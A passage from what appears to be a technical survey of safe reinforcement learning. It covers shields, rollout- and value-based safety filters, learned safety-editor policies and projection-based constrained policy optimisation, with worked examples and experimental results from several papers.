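|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | not possible | 0 | 0.011 |
| Middle | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.110 |
| Edge | 0.110 | 0.199 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the robot is allowed to step onto the middle row and travel along it. At 0.015, it can step onto the middle row but must try to leave immediately. At 0.01, it is not allowed to leave the dry row, so it cannot reach a goal on a wet row.

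The threshold limits the risk of each decision, but not the total risk of the journey. Suppose the robot travels 20 cells along the middle row and steps back whenever it slides to the edge. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits every move, yet the robot ends up in the lava about 20 per cent of the time. This happens because the shield calculates the risk of each move as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the robot takes another small risk at the next step.

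Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that has four steps and must keep its total probability of failure within 0.1. At each step it can take a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. If the shield permits the risky action whenever acting safely afterwards would keep the risk from that step onward within the limit, it will permit it all four times, and the total risk will be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. To keep the total within 0.1, the shield must track whether the agent has already taken the risky action, so that the limit applies to the whole episode, as a total-cost limit does. A threshold of zero avoids the problem because no risk accumulates.

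If an agent faces a small, unavoidable risk of failure at every step, it is certain to fail eventually. Designers therefore often compute risk over a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

### Shielded training in MiniGrid

Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shields in reinforcement learning to the practical difficulty of writing the model in a specialist language and connecting the software that analyses it to the training code. They built a Python library, TempestPy, to make the connection, and extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid tasks, with slippery tiles and other moving agents.

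One command generates the model from the grid task. The library then computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training begins. A wrapper around the task gives the agent a mask of permitted actions at each step. For tasks outside this collection, the user still has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states.

The experiments tested the workflow on two tasks, with five training runs for each setting. The unshielded agents used PPO and the shielded ones used its masked version. In the first task, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a slip probability of 0.1. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both earned high reward early in training, with only a few falls. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward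 but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

In the second task, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shield's threshold was zero, and its model allowed for any move the opponent could make, although the opponent actually followed a fixed route. The shielded agent learned quickly and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, so it kept getting caught and its reward stayed low.

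The comparison favours the shield because the software generated its model from the task itself, so the shielded agent started with accurate information about the dangers, while the unshielded agent had to learn them by failing. The study is good evidence that a shield works when its model is right, but it doesn't compare shields with other methods designed for safety, because the unshielded agent was an ordinary reward-seeking agent with a penalty for failure.

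### Fallback policies and the checks that trigger them

A fallback filter doesn't need a list of every state, only a fallback policy and a monitor that triggers it.

A value-based monitor uses a safety value, which scores each action in each state to separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Sue and colleagues learned this value with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action. They gave the agent a safety reward between 0 and 1 for every step outside the forbidden region and a penalty for entering it. Discounting would shrink a fixed penalty if the agent entered the region much later, so a state from which entry is unavoidable could still have a positive value. They therefore made the penalty grow with time so that it always outweighs the earlier rewards.

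The filter executes the proposed action if its safety value is above a threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest safety value. If the values are exact, a threshold of zero keeps the system inside the safe set. Learned values are inexact, so in practice the threshold had to be much higher. In a simulated driving task, Sue and colleagues set it to about 67, and the car stayed safe in every test episode. The filtered policy's average return was 7.1, compared with 2.8 for a Lagrangian method that was equally safe. An unfiltered policy averaged 46 but stayed safe in fewer than 2 per cent of episodes. On a real soft robotic limb, the threshold had to be 90 because the simulator used for training had an error of about 15 degrees. The limb stayed within its limit of 30 degrees, but the filter was very cautious.

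A rollout-based monitor simulates what would happen if the system took the proposed action and then followed the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the simulation reaches a state known to be safe. Suppose the car from earlier is travelling at 10 m/s, 10.5 m from the wall, and the reward policy proposes coasting. In the simulation, the car coasts 1 m in one control step and then needs 10 m to stop, half a metre more than it has left. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal, and the car brakes fully. If the wall were 12 m away, the simulated car would stop in time and the monitor would accept the proposal.

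The safety guarantee holds because the car starts in a state from which the fallback can stop it, and every action the monitor accepts leads to another such state, as does every step of the fallback. It holds however badly the reward policy behaves, provided the simulation is accurate and the final state really is safe. The fallback can be a neural network with no guarantee of its own, because the monitor checks its outcome each time. Oh and colleagues used such a network for a simulated robot car and ran the simulation for up to 100 steps. The known safe state was standing still, which is safe among fixed obstacles but not on a motorway.

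The value-based and rollout-based monitors therefore have different weaknesses. An exact safety value would permit every safe action, but Oh and colleagues report that the standard numerical method for computing one does not scale beyond about six state variables. Their robot car had at least 40, so they had to learn the value, and a learned value does not guarantee safety. In their Safety Gymnasium tests, the value-based monitor allowed some violations and the rollout-based one allowed none. However, the rollout-based monitor rejects safe actions if its fallback is weak. If the car's fallback braked at only 2.5 m/s², the car would need 20 m to stop, and the monitor would start to intervene at about twice the distance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this family by the set of states in which each does not intervene.

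Some filters combine a fallback with projection. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first searches the actions that a learned safety critic accepts for the one closest to the proposed action. It uses a learned fallback policy only if it finds no acceptable action within a fixed number of search steps.

### When stopping stalls the task

Model predictive shielding uses a rollout-based monitor with a simple fallback, such as braking to a stop. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this can prevent an agent from finishing its task. Suppose an obstacle lies between a robot and its goal. The reward policy heads straight for the goal, the monitor rejects the action and the robot brakes, and the same happens at the next step. The robot stays safe, but it never learns to go round the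 obstacle because the fallback never steers it that way. Sue and colleagues warn that their filter can also cause deadlock when the task and the safety limit conflict strongly.

Banerjee and colleagues measure the loss as recovery regret. This is the best return available from a state minus the return from taking the fallback's action there and then acting optimally, averaged over the states where the fallback takes over.

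Their dynamic version keeps the same monitor but replaces the fallback's action with the first step of a plan. When the monitor rejects a proposal, a planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

subject to the condition that the original fallback could still rescue the robot from every state along the way. The sum is the reward over the next n steps, and Q is the reward policy's own critic, which estimates everything after that. In one of their illustrations, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, but a puddle beyond the planner's range makes one side worse. The critic's estimate lets the planner choose the better side. The robot carries out the first action of the plan and then repeats the whole check. If the planner finds nothing, the original fallback takes over, so the safety guarantee remains.

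The reward policy's training data also include a large penalty for each rejected proposal, together with the action the robot took instead and the reward for that action. The policy thus gradually learns to choose the planner's actions itself.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that, with enough search, recovery regret shrinks at least in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the plan length. This bound is weak for short plans. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the five-step plans they used, γⁿ is still about 0.95, so good recovery depends mainly on the accuracy of the critic.

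They tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, five with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles or rotating walls. The moving tasks used two kinds of robot, one that could accelerate in any direction and one with two driven wheels. The table gives averages over five training runs for the moving tasks:

| Task | Robot | Interventions per episode, simple fallback | With planner | Return, simple fallback | With planner |
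|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One rotating wall | any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | any direction | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thicker walls | any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One rotating wall | two wheels | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
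| Two rotating walls | two wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thicker walls | two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The planner cut the filter's average number of interventions per episode by 76 per cent, from about 90 to 21. (The paper's text gives averages of 124.1 and 24.7, which don't match its table.) The planner helped most where the simple fallback left the robot stuck, and made little difference with a single rotating wall. It helped less when the two-wheeled robot had to avoid moving obstacles, where the filter still intervened 105 times per episode.

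The robot's paths explain the largest gains. With two thick walls, the simple fallback pushed the robot back whenever it tried to pass through the gap in the outer wall. By the end of training, in most runs, the robot that could move in any direction still hadn't got past that wall. Interventions became rarer during training with the planner, but in many tasks they became more frequent with the simple fallback, because the reward policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal.

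On the task with two thick walls, planning one step ahead did not work, but planning five steps ahead eventually performed as well as planning nine. All these results rely on a perfect model of a deterministic environment. The monitor uses this model to check the fallback, and the planner uses it to predict where each action leads.

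## Learning the perturbation with a second policy

The corrections described so far rely on knowledge of what is dangerous, such as a model of a sensor, an abstract game or a braking manoeuvre that engineers trust. Often nobody has that knowledge. If a racing car perceives the track as a 96-by-96-pixel image, an engineer has no obvious quantity on which to build a barrier function, and a map of forbidden states is no use if the track changes every episode. But the agent still receives a cost each time something goes wrong, and a second neural network can learn from that signal to correct the first network's actions.

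Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, give two reasons for using two networks instead of one. First, avoiding a collision usually takes a few steps of foresight, while reaching a goal may take hundreds, so a network that handles only safety may learn faster. Second, a correction redirects an unsafe action instead of only discouraging it, as a penalty does, so the agent can keep exploring beyond the obstacle.

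### SEditor: one policy proposes, another edits

In their method, SEditor, the reward policy proposes an action â. The editor, a second policy, takes the state and the proposal and outputs an edit Δa. With actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the agent executes

$$a=\operatorname{clip}(\hat a+2\,\Delta a,\,-1,\,1)$$

If the proposal is 0.6 and the edit is −0.25, the executed action is 0.6 + 2 × (−0.25) = 0.1. Doubling the edit gives the editor full control, since an edit of −1 turns even a proposal of 1 into −1. Yu and colleagues chose addition because most proposals are already safe, so the right edit is usually close to zero, which is easy for a network to learn.

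The two policies have different objectives:

$$\text{reward policy: }\max\ \mathbb{E}\,[Q(s,a)]\qquad\qquad \text{editor: }\min\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(a,\hat a)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\,]$$

Q is the reward critic, Q_c is a matching critic for future cost, d measures how much the edit changes the proposal, and λ is a weight on cost. Both critics score the action after editing. The cost critic learns by moving its estimate towards

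$$c_t+\gamma\,Q_c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

which is the cost just incurred plus the discounted estimate for the next edited action. A crash first raises the estimate for the action just before it, then for the action before that, and so on. The editor can therefore learn to intervene before a state becomes irrecoverable, which the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues cannot do because it predicts only the next sensor reading.

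Earlier corrections measured an edit by how far it moved the action. SEditor measures the reward the edit is predicted to lose:

$$d(a,\hat a)=\max\big(0,\;Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,a)\big)$$

This is called a hinge distance because it is zero whenever the edited action is at least as good as the proposal. Suppose the critic gives the proposal a value of 10. One edit moves the action by 0.2 and lowers its value to 7, while another moves it by 1.2 but lowers the value only to 9.8. The first edit has the smaller squared distance (0.04 against 1.44), but the second has the smaller hinge distance (0.2 against 3).

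Yu and colleagues found both kinds of edit in one racing episode. With an obstacle ahead, the reward policy steered left and the editor steered right, a large change that did not reduce the predicted reward. Later, the car was at the edge of the track and about to miss the next stretch, so even a slight change of steering greatly reduced the predicted reward.

### What SEditor achieved

Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 14 simulated tasks. Twelve came from the Safety Gym collection, where each of two robots had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, at two levels of clutter. In the other two, a car had to complete a racetrack quickly, either without leaving the track or without hitting obstacles on it. The layout changed every episode. The target was at most 5 violations in 10,000 steps, a fiftieth of the limit used in the original Safety Gym experiments. To make this target achievable,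 they gave the robots a 64-beam lidar that detects the shapes of objects, whereas the original has 16 beams and detects only their centres.

They scored each method by multiplying two ratios. The first is the target violation rate divided by the actual rate, capped at 1. The second is the method's task performance divided by that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm, trained for reward alone. A method that matches SAC's performance but breaks the limits twice as often as allowed scores 0.5. Each method had nine training runs per task:

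| Method | All 14 tasks | Staying on the track | Avoiding obstacles on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEditor | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.57 |
| SAC with a learned cost weight and a double-size policy network | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| FOCOPS | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| SAC, reward only | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

On four of the Safety Gym tasks, SEditor succeeded about as often as reward-only SAC, with up to 200 times fewer violations. It earned more reward than SAC in the task of staying on the track, partly because a car that isn't penalised for leaving the track easily gets lost.

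The fairest comparison is with the double-size SAC, which uses the same kind of learning algorithm as SEditor and has as much network capacity as SEditor's two policies together. FOCOPS and PPO-Lag were at a disadvantage because they can learn only from recent data. On the Safety Gym tasks, SEditor's average score was about 50 per cent higher than the double-size SAC's. When Yu and colleagues extended training to 10 million steps, the lead shrank to 17 per cent, and the double-size SAC did better on two of the 12 tasks. Much of SEditor's advantage on these tasks therefore came from learning faster.

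In one further experiment, replacing the hinge distance with squared distance made little difference in Safety Gym but greatly reduced reward in the racing tasks, and with obstacles on the track the car hardly learned. In another, letting the editor overwrite the proposal instead of adding to it hurt performance in Safety Gym but not in racing. The size of the edits probably explains this. In a box-pushing task most edits were close to zero, while in the obstacle race many were close to −1 or 1.

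### How complete the separation is

An edit of 1 produces an action of 1 whatever the proposal was. In the obstacle race, the editor was therefore often driving the car itself, so it also had to learn what earns reward. It learns this through the hinge distance. When an edit loses reward, the term Q(s, â) doesn't depend on the editor, so minimising the editor's objective is the same as maximising

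$$Q(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)$$

This is the objective of a single policy trained with a weighted cost penalty. In SEditor, the reward policy no longer has to balance reward against cost, but the editor does. The weight λ also remains, although training adjusts it automatically.

FAITH, the learned filter of Zhang and colleagues, separates the two aims more fully. Its training loss is

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;Q_h(s,a)+\delta\big)$$

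where Q_h predicts the worst future violation (positive if there will be one) and δ is a safety margin. Reward does not appear, and the safety term is zero once an action is predicted to be safe by a sufficient margin. But this loss has a weight too, which rises during training to a maximum that the designer chooses. With a quarter of the chosen maximum, the share of safe episodes fell from 100 to 0.01 per cent in the task with a point on a line, and to about 95 per cent in a driving task. Doubling the maximum kept every episode safe and cost a little reward. The weight must therefore be large enough, but its exact value matters less above that level.

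Although SEditor separates reward optimisation from constraint satisfaction, Yu and colleagues say that an engineer could not take an existing reward policy and train only the editor. As the editor changes, the same proposed action leads to different executed actions, so the best proposal changes too. They recommend fine-tuning a pretrained policy alongside the editor, but did not test this.

A frozen policy can still benefit from a learned edit. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand to move an object into a series of target positions, froze that policy, and trained a second one to add corrections that prevent drops. Until the object falls, the second policy earns a reward at each step of

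$$\frac{1}{1+w\,\|\Delta a\|^2/16}$$

where 16 is the number of joints. An uncorrected step earns 1, and larger corrections earn less. The weight w is an input to the network, so an operator can change how strongly the filter intervenes without retraining it.

On the real hand, with motion capture tracking the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts. The share of targets reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 per cent, as expected, since the filter receives no information about the target. Training the filter took about 4 hours, compared with at least 28 hours for retraining the task policy. However, Chuang and colleagues had to train a separate filter for each object and each task policy.

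### A safe agent that imitates an unsafe one

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, separate the two aims during training only. A baseline agent learns to maximise reward. A safe agent learns to choose actions as close as possible to the baseline's, subject to a limit on how often it may violate safety:

$$\min_{\pi_S}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\pi_S(s)-\pi_B(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to the safety limit}$$

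Here π_B is the baseline policy and π_S is the safe one. Unlike SEditor's editor, the safe agent takes only the state as input, so it can run without the baseline after training. The baseline can stay frozen or be a hand-written controller because it serves only as an example to imitate, and corrections never change the effect of the baseline's actions.

They first trained both agents together on a simulated four-legged robot that had to run along a corridor without exceeding 1.5 m/s. After a million steps, the safe agent's return was 898, compared with 330 to 571 for four methods that optimise reward directly under a safety limit. Three of those methods eventually reached 915 to 944, but they needed 10 million steps, while the safe agent needed only 500,000. Zhang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only a near-optimal policy. The safe agent aims to stay close to the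 baseline's actions rather than to earn the most reward safely, and these goals can conflict sharply if the only safe route leads away from the baseline's.

In a second task, a robot arm had to push a cube to a target with an obstacle in the way. The baseline was a frozen, pretrained policy that ignored the obstacle. The safe agent learned to push the cube along a curve and eventually succeeded in about 80 per cent of trials. Adding a learned safety layer to the same pretrained policy gave a success rate of about 50 per cent. The researchers attribute the lower rate partly to the layer's short look-ahead.

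### Scaling actions down

An additive edit can completely replace the action that the reward policy proposes. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the second network, a regulator, to making actions smaller. The regulator outputs a factor ρ between 0 and 1 for each component of the action, and the agent multiplies each component by its factor before acting. For example, factors of 0.5 and 1 turn the action (0.8, −0.4) into (0.4, −0.4). The reward policy still determines the sign of every component.

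The regulator's inputs are the state, the proposed action and its predicted cost. Two cost critics make the prediction, and the regulator receives the higher one as a precaution against underestimating the danger. It learns by minimising

$$\beta\,Q_c(s,\rho\odot a)-\kappa\log\rho$$

where ⊙ means component-by-component multiplication, and β and κ are fixed weights. Without the second term, the regulator could minimise cost by stopping the agent altogether. The logarithm prevents this because the penalty grows without limit as ρ approaches zero.

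Suppose the action has one component and its predicted cost is proportional to its size, so Q_c = kρ, where k is the predicted cost of the unscaled action. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ = κ/(βk), capped at 1. With the weights that worked best in the researchers' tests, β = 10 and κ = 0.0015, a predicted cost of 0.0003 halves the action and a predicted cost of 0.003 reduces it to a twentieth. The ratio of the two weights determines how cautious the regulator is, and the designer has to tune it by hand.

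The method assumes that smaller actions are safer and that doing nothing is safe. These assumptions suit limits on speed, torque or contact force, but the method fails when a small action is unsafe. Suppose the car from earlier is travelling at 10 m/s and is 10.5 m from a wall. It must start braking at once, because it needs 10 m to stop at full braking. If the reward policy proposes accelerating, the regulator can at best reduce this to coasting, and the car still crashes. If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², scaling the action down weakens the braking further. Similarly, scaling down a drone's thrust can make it fall.

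Even where stopping is safe, scaling actions towards zero works only if a zero action stops the agent. In SEditor's racing tasks, an accelerator value of −1 means no acceleration and 1 means full acceleration, so scaling −1 towards zero would press the accelerator.

Dawood and colleagues tested the regulator on five simulated robots that incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit, a task that fits its assumptions well. They added it to SAC and to TD3, another common algorithm, and ran each method three times. They mainly measured the return-to-cost ratio, which is the total return divided by the cost accumulated during training. This ratio measures efficiency but does not show whether an agent kept its cost within a limit. For example, a return of 2,000 with a cost of 200 gives the same ratio as a return of 200 with a cost of 20.

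They report up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods. That figure compares the TD3 version with PPO-PID, a single-policy method with a learned cost weight, on one robot, Walker2d. The table gives each rival's accumulated cost as a multiple of the regulator's:

| Robot | PPO-PID against TD3 regulator | SEditor against TD3 regulator | SEditor against SAC regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 60.1 | 24.8 | 16.2 |
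| HalfCheetah | 19.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Swimmer | 34.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Walker2d | 126.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Of the competing methods, SEditor is the most similar in design to the regulator, and its cost was at most about three times the regulator's on every task except Ant. On Walker2d, SEditor had half the cost of the SAC version, but the SAC version earned nearly three times the return.

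### Before the cost critic is accurate

None of these methods keeps an agent safe early in training. The correction depends on the critic's accuracy, and the critic learns what is dangerous from violations. Yu and colleagues state that an agent without prior safety knowledge can meet its cost limit only in the long run. SEditor takes its first 10,000 steps before any training. Even late in training, its violation rate sometimes oscillated around the target, possibly because new training overwrote what the networks had learned earlier.

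In the other methods, the correction starts weak. FAITH's filter initially passes actions through almost unchanged. Zhang, Yan and colleagues say they aim to learn "safety" rather than to learn "safely". They start with no weight on safety, so their safe agent first copies the unsafe baseline. The baseline also chooses about half of the actions during training, and on the four-legged robot the baseline violated the limits at almost every step.

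In one set of runs, the regulator's accumulated cost was only 6 after 100,000 steps, and reached 412 after a million. The early cost was probably low because the robot was still running too slowly to exceed the speed limit often, as its return at 100,000 steps was about three quarters of its final level. An untrained policy near a cliff edge could violate its constraint from the start.

One way around the problem is to let the violations happen in simulation. Chuang and colleagues trained their filter on simulated drops, so it was already trained when the real hand made its first attempt. The filter's protection then depends on how well the simulation matches reality. When the hand relied on a wrist camera instead of motion capture, the filter reduced drops of a wineglass only from 51 to 40 in 300 attempts. The system's estimates of the glass's position had large errors that did not occur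 in simulation.

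## Correcting the policy update instead of the action

Most of the corrections described so far have to keep running after training. A filter needs its own model or critic, and it has to finish its calculation within every control step. If training can produce a policy that respects the limit by itself, the designer can deploy it without a filter. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) gives another reason to want such a policy. If later training makes a policy forget how to act safely, a filter overrides the bad actions, which hides the forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

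### A reward step followed by a projection

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, a method that corrects the policy's weights each time training changes them. PCPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates three quantities from the results. The reward gradient g_r is the direction of weight change that raises the return fastest, and the cost gradient g_c is the direction that raises the total cost fastest. The difference b = J_c − d is the policy's total cost J_c minus its limit d, so it is negative when the policy is under the limit.

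The first step improves reward and ignores cost. It is an ordinary step of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which moves as far along the reward gradient as it can while staying close to the current policy, because the gradients are reliable only near that policy. TRPO measures the change in policy by the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, and keeps the average divergence at or below a small number δ. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region. For small changes Δ to the weights, the divergence is about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where the matrix H describes how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities.

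The second step moves the weights to the nearest point where the predicted cost is within the limit. If θ stands for the weights, the two steps are

$$\theta_{k+\frac12}=\theta_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_r^\top H^{-1}g_r}}\;H^{-1}g_r$$

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_{k+\frac12}-\max\left(0,\;\frac{g_c^\top(\theta_{k+\frac12}-\theta_k)+b}{g_c^\top L^{-1}g_c}\right)L^{-1}g_c$$

The second line is the safety-layer formula of Dalal and colleagues, with weights in place of actions. The matrix L determines how the projection measures distance. With L = H, the projection changes the action probabilities as little as possible (KL projection), and with L equal to the identity matrix, it changes the weights as little as possible (Euclidean projection).

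Suppose the policy has two weights, H is the identity matrix, the reward step is (0.6, 0.8), and the cost gradient is (1, 0). The current cost is 0.2 under the limit, so b = −0.2. The reward step would raise the predicted cost by 0.6, putting it 0.4 over the limit. The projection subtracts 0.4 × (1, 0) and returns (0.2, 0.8), which brings the predicted cost to the limit. The second weight still changes by the full 0.8 because it has no effect on cost.

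When H is not the identity, the two projections differ, and the Euclidean one can stop training too early. Suppose H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, the policy is exactly at its cost limit, the reward gradient is (1, 4) and the cost gradient is (1, 1). The reward step then points along (1, 1), and Euclidean projection cancels it. Training stops, although a step along (−1, 1) would raise reward without raising cost. KL projection turns the same reward step into a step along (−1, 1). In the experiments of Yang, Rosca and colleagues, KL projection gave steadier gains in reward, while Euclidean projection satisfied the cost limit better. They attribute the second result to poor estimates of H, which can point the KL correction in a bad direction.

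For KL projection from a policy that already satisfies the limit, they proved two bounds:

$$J_r(\pi_{k+1})\ge J_r(\pi_k)-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε_c is the largest effect that the new choice of action has on expected future cost in any state, and ε_r is the same for reward. With δ = 0.0001, the value used in the experiments, and a discount factor of 0.99, the cost may exceed the limit by as much as 140 times ε_c. An ε_c of 0.1 would therefore permit an excess of 14, while the discounted limit in the earlier example was only about 2.5. Actual violations may be much smaller, but the bound is too loose to serve as a safety guarantee.

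The experiments covered simulated robots that had to circle or gather objects and two traffic-control problems, with five runs per task. On average, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15 per cent more reward than the best earlier methods. With the simplest robot, it had 66 times fewer violations than the main competing method in the circle task and 15 times fewer in the gather task, for the same gain in reward.

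### One problem, two steps or alternating steps

That rival was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had introduced three years earlier. It uses the same estimates but finds the whole step at once:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g_r^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_c^\top\Delta+b\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta$$

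When the plain reward step would break the limit, CPO follows the boundary of the cost constraint, as *CSPO* (2026) describes, and goes as far along it as the trust region allows. In the example, the trust region is a circle of radius 1, so CPO's step is (0.2, 0.98). PCPO's projection only removes the unsafe part of the step, which makes the step shorter. If the reward gradient has length 1, CPO's step gains 0.90 in predicted reward and PCPO's gains 0.76. Separating the two aims therefore slows progress a little when the policy is within its limit.

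*CRPO* (2020) goes further by using separate updates for reward and constraints. Each update aims to increase reward unless the policy exceeds a limit, in which case it aims only to reduce that violation. CRPO needs no projection or adjustable penalty weight, and it works with any common policy-optimisation algorithm. However, a reward update can take the policy over a limit, and CRPO starts to correct this only at the next update.

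The table compares the three methods' steps in the example and in a variant where the policy starts 1.5 over its limit, with CRPO assumed to use trust-region steps of the same size.

| Starting cost | PCPO | CPO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 under the limit | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.98) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 1.5 over the limit | (−1.5, 0.8) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

In the second row, no step inside the trust region can lower the cost by 1.5, so CPO's problem has no solution. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost fastest. Yang, Rosca and colleagues argue that this makes learning slow, and that PCPO avoids the difficulty because its projection always has a solution. But PCPO's step in this row has a length of 1.7, well outside the trust region, where the gradients may no longer predict the cost correctly. Their own bounds reflect this. For a policy that starts over its limit,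 they replace δ with

$$\delta+\frac{b^2}{2\,g_c^\top H^{-1}g_c}$$

which raises it from 0.5 to about 1.6 here. A large correction is thus least reliable when the policy most needs one.

PCPO also has trouble enforcing several constraints at once. Yang, Rosca and colleagues suggest projecting onto each constraint in turn, but a single pass can leave one of them violated, as it can when a filter corrects actions.

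### When the predicted cost is wrong

Both PCPO and CPO predict the cost of a policy that has never run. They assume that cost changes linearly with the weights and that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. If a small change in steering makes a car take a different road, the old policy's episodes contain no information about the hazards there, so the predicted cost may be far too low.

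Estimating costs from sampled episodes adds a further error. The earlier policy has a cost of 100 in one episode in ten and no cost in the rest, so its average cost just meets the limit of 10. In a batch of 20 episodes, there is a 12 per cent chance that none has any cost. The estimated cost is then zero, and so is the cost gradient if the algorithm estimates it from that batch alone. The projection therefore leaves the reward step unchanged, although the policy is already at its limit. Even with perfect estimates, the projection would accept this policy, and nothing would intervene during a costly episode.

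According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CPO implementations guard against some of these errors by shortening a proposed step until it passes a check on estimated reward and cost. Yang, Rosca and colleagues present the projection as a way to avoid this search, but the version of PCPO in OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, also runs it, as the library's documentation page *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* shows. The check uses the same batch of episodes as the step, so it can detect errors caused by a curved cost function but not those caused by an unlucky sample.

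Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit if the estimates were exact and the starting policy were safe. It adds to the predicted cost a penalty that grows with the distance from the old policy. They replaced the penalty with a trust region because the stricter update takes very small steps when the discount factor is close to 1.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, brought the penalty back. Their method, CUP, also takes a reward step and then projects, but it requires that

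$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_c\big]+\beta\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi)}\;\le\;d$$

The middle term predicts how much the new policy will change the cost. CUP calculates it with generalised advantage estimation, which blends short-range and long-range estimates of an action's effect to reduce noise. The discount factor γ̃ is adjusted for this blend. The last term makes the limit stricter as the policy moves away from the old one. CUP minimises the distance to the reward step by ordinary gradient descent, with a multiplier that rises while the estimated cost is too high, so it doesn't need a linear approximation of the left-hand side. It also avoids inverting H, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

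Yang, Ji and colleagues tested CUP on five simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per task. Its average cost ended below the limit on all five, while CPO exceeded the limit on three tasks and PCPO on four. PCPO's cost was 175 on the Ant robot, where the limit was 103, and 74 on Swimmer, where the limit was 24.5. PCPO had kept to its limits much better in the original PCPO experiments. Those experiments used a very small trust region, which reduces the straight-line error, but the tasks also differed.

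The theory behind CUP is weaker than these results. Its bound on constraint violation includes a term that grows with the number of states whenever the estimator blends in longer-range estimates. The simulated robots have infinitely many states because their state spaces are continuous, so the bound doesn't limit how much they violate the constraint.

### Cost limits near zero

A positive limit on average cost allows occasional collisions, so *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) sets the limit to zero, which rules out violations.

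With this limit, almost every policy initially exceeds it, and CPO spends much of its training without optimising reward. It tends to find a policy that stays safe by doing very little. Completing the task would require attempts that temporarily raise the cost, which CPO doesn't allow. Kanwar and colleagues found that the angle between CPO's updates and the reward gradient was mostly around or above 90 degrees, so most updates left reward about the same or reduced it.

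Their method computes a full reward step Δ_r and a full cost-reducing step Δ_c, each as large as the trust region allows, and mixes them:

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c$$

It chooses the smallest μ for which the mixture achieves at least a fraction β of the cost reduction that Δ_c alone would achieve. The safety bias β is set to 0.75.

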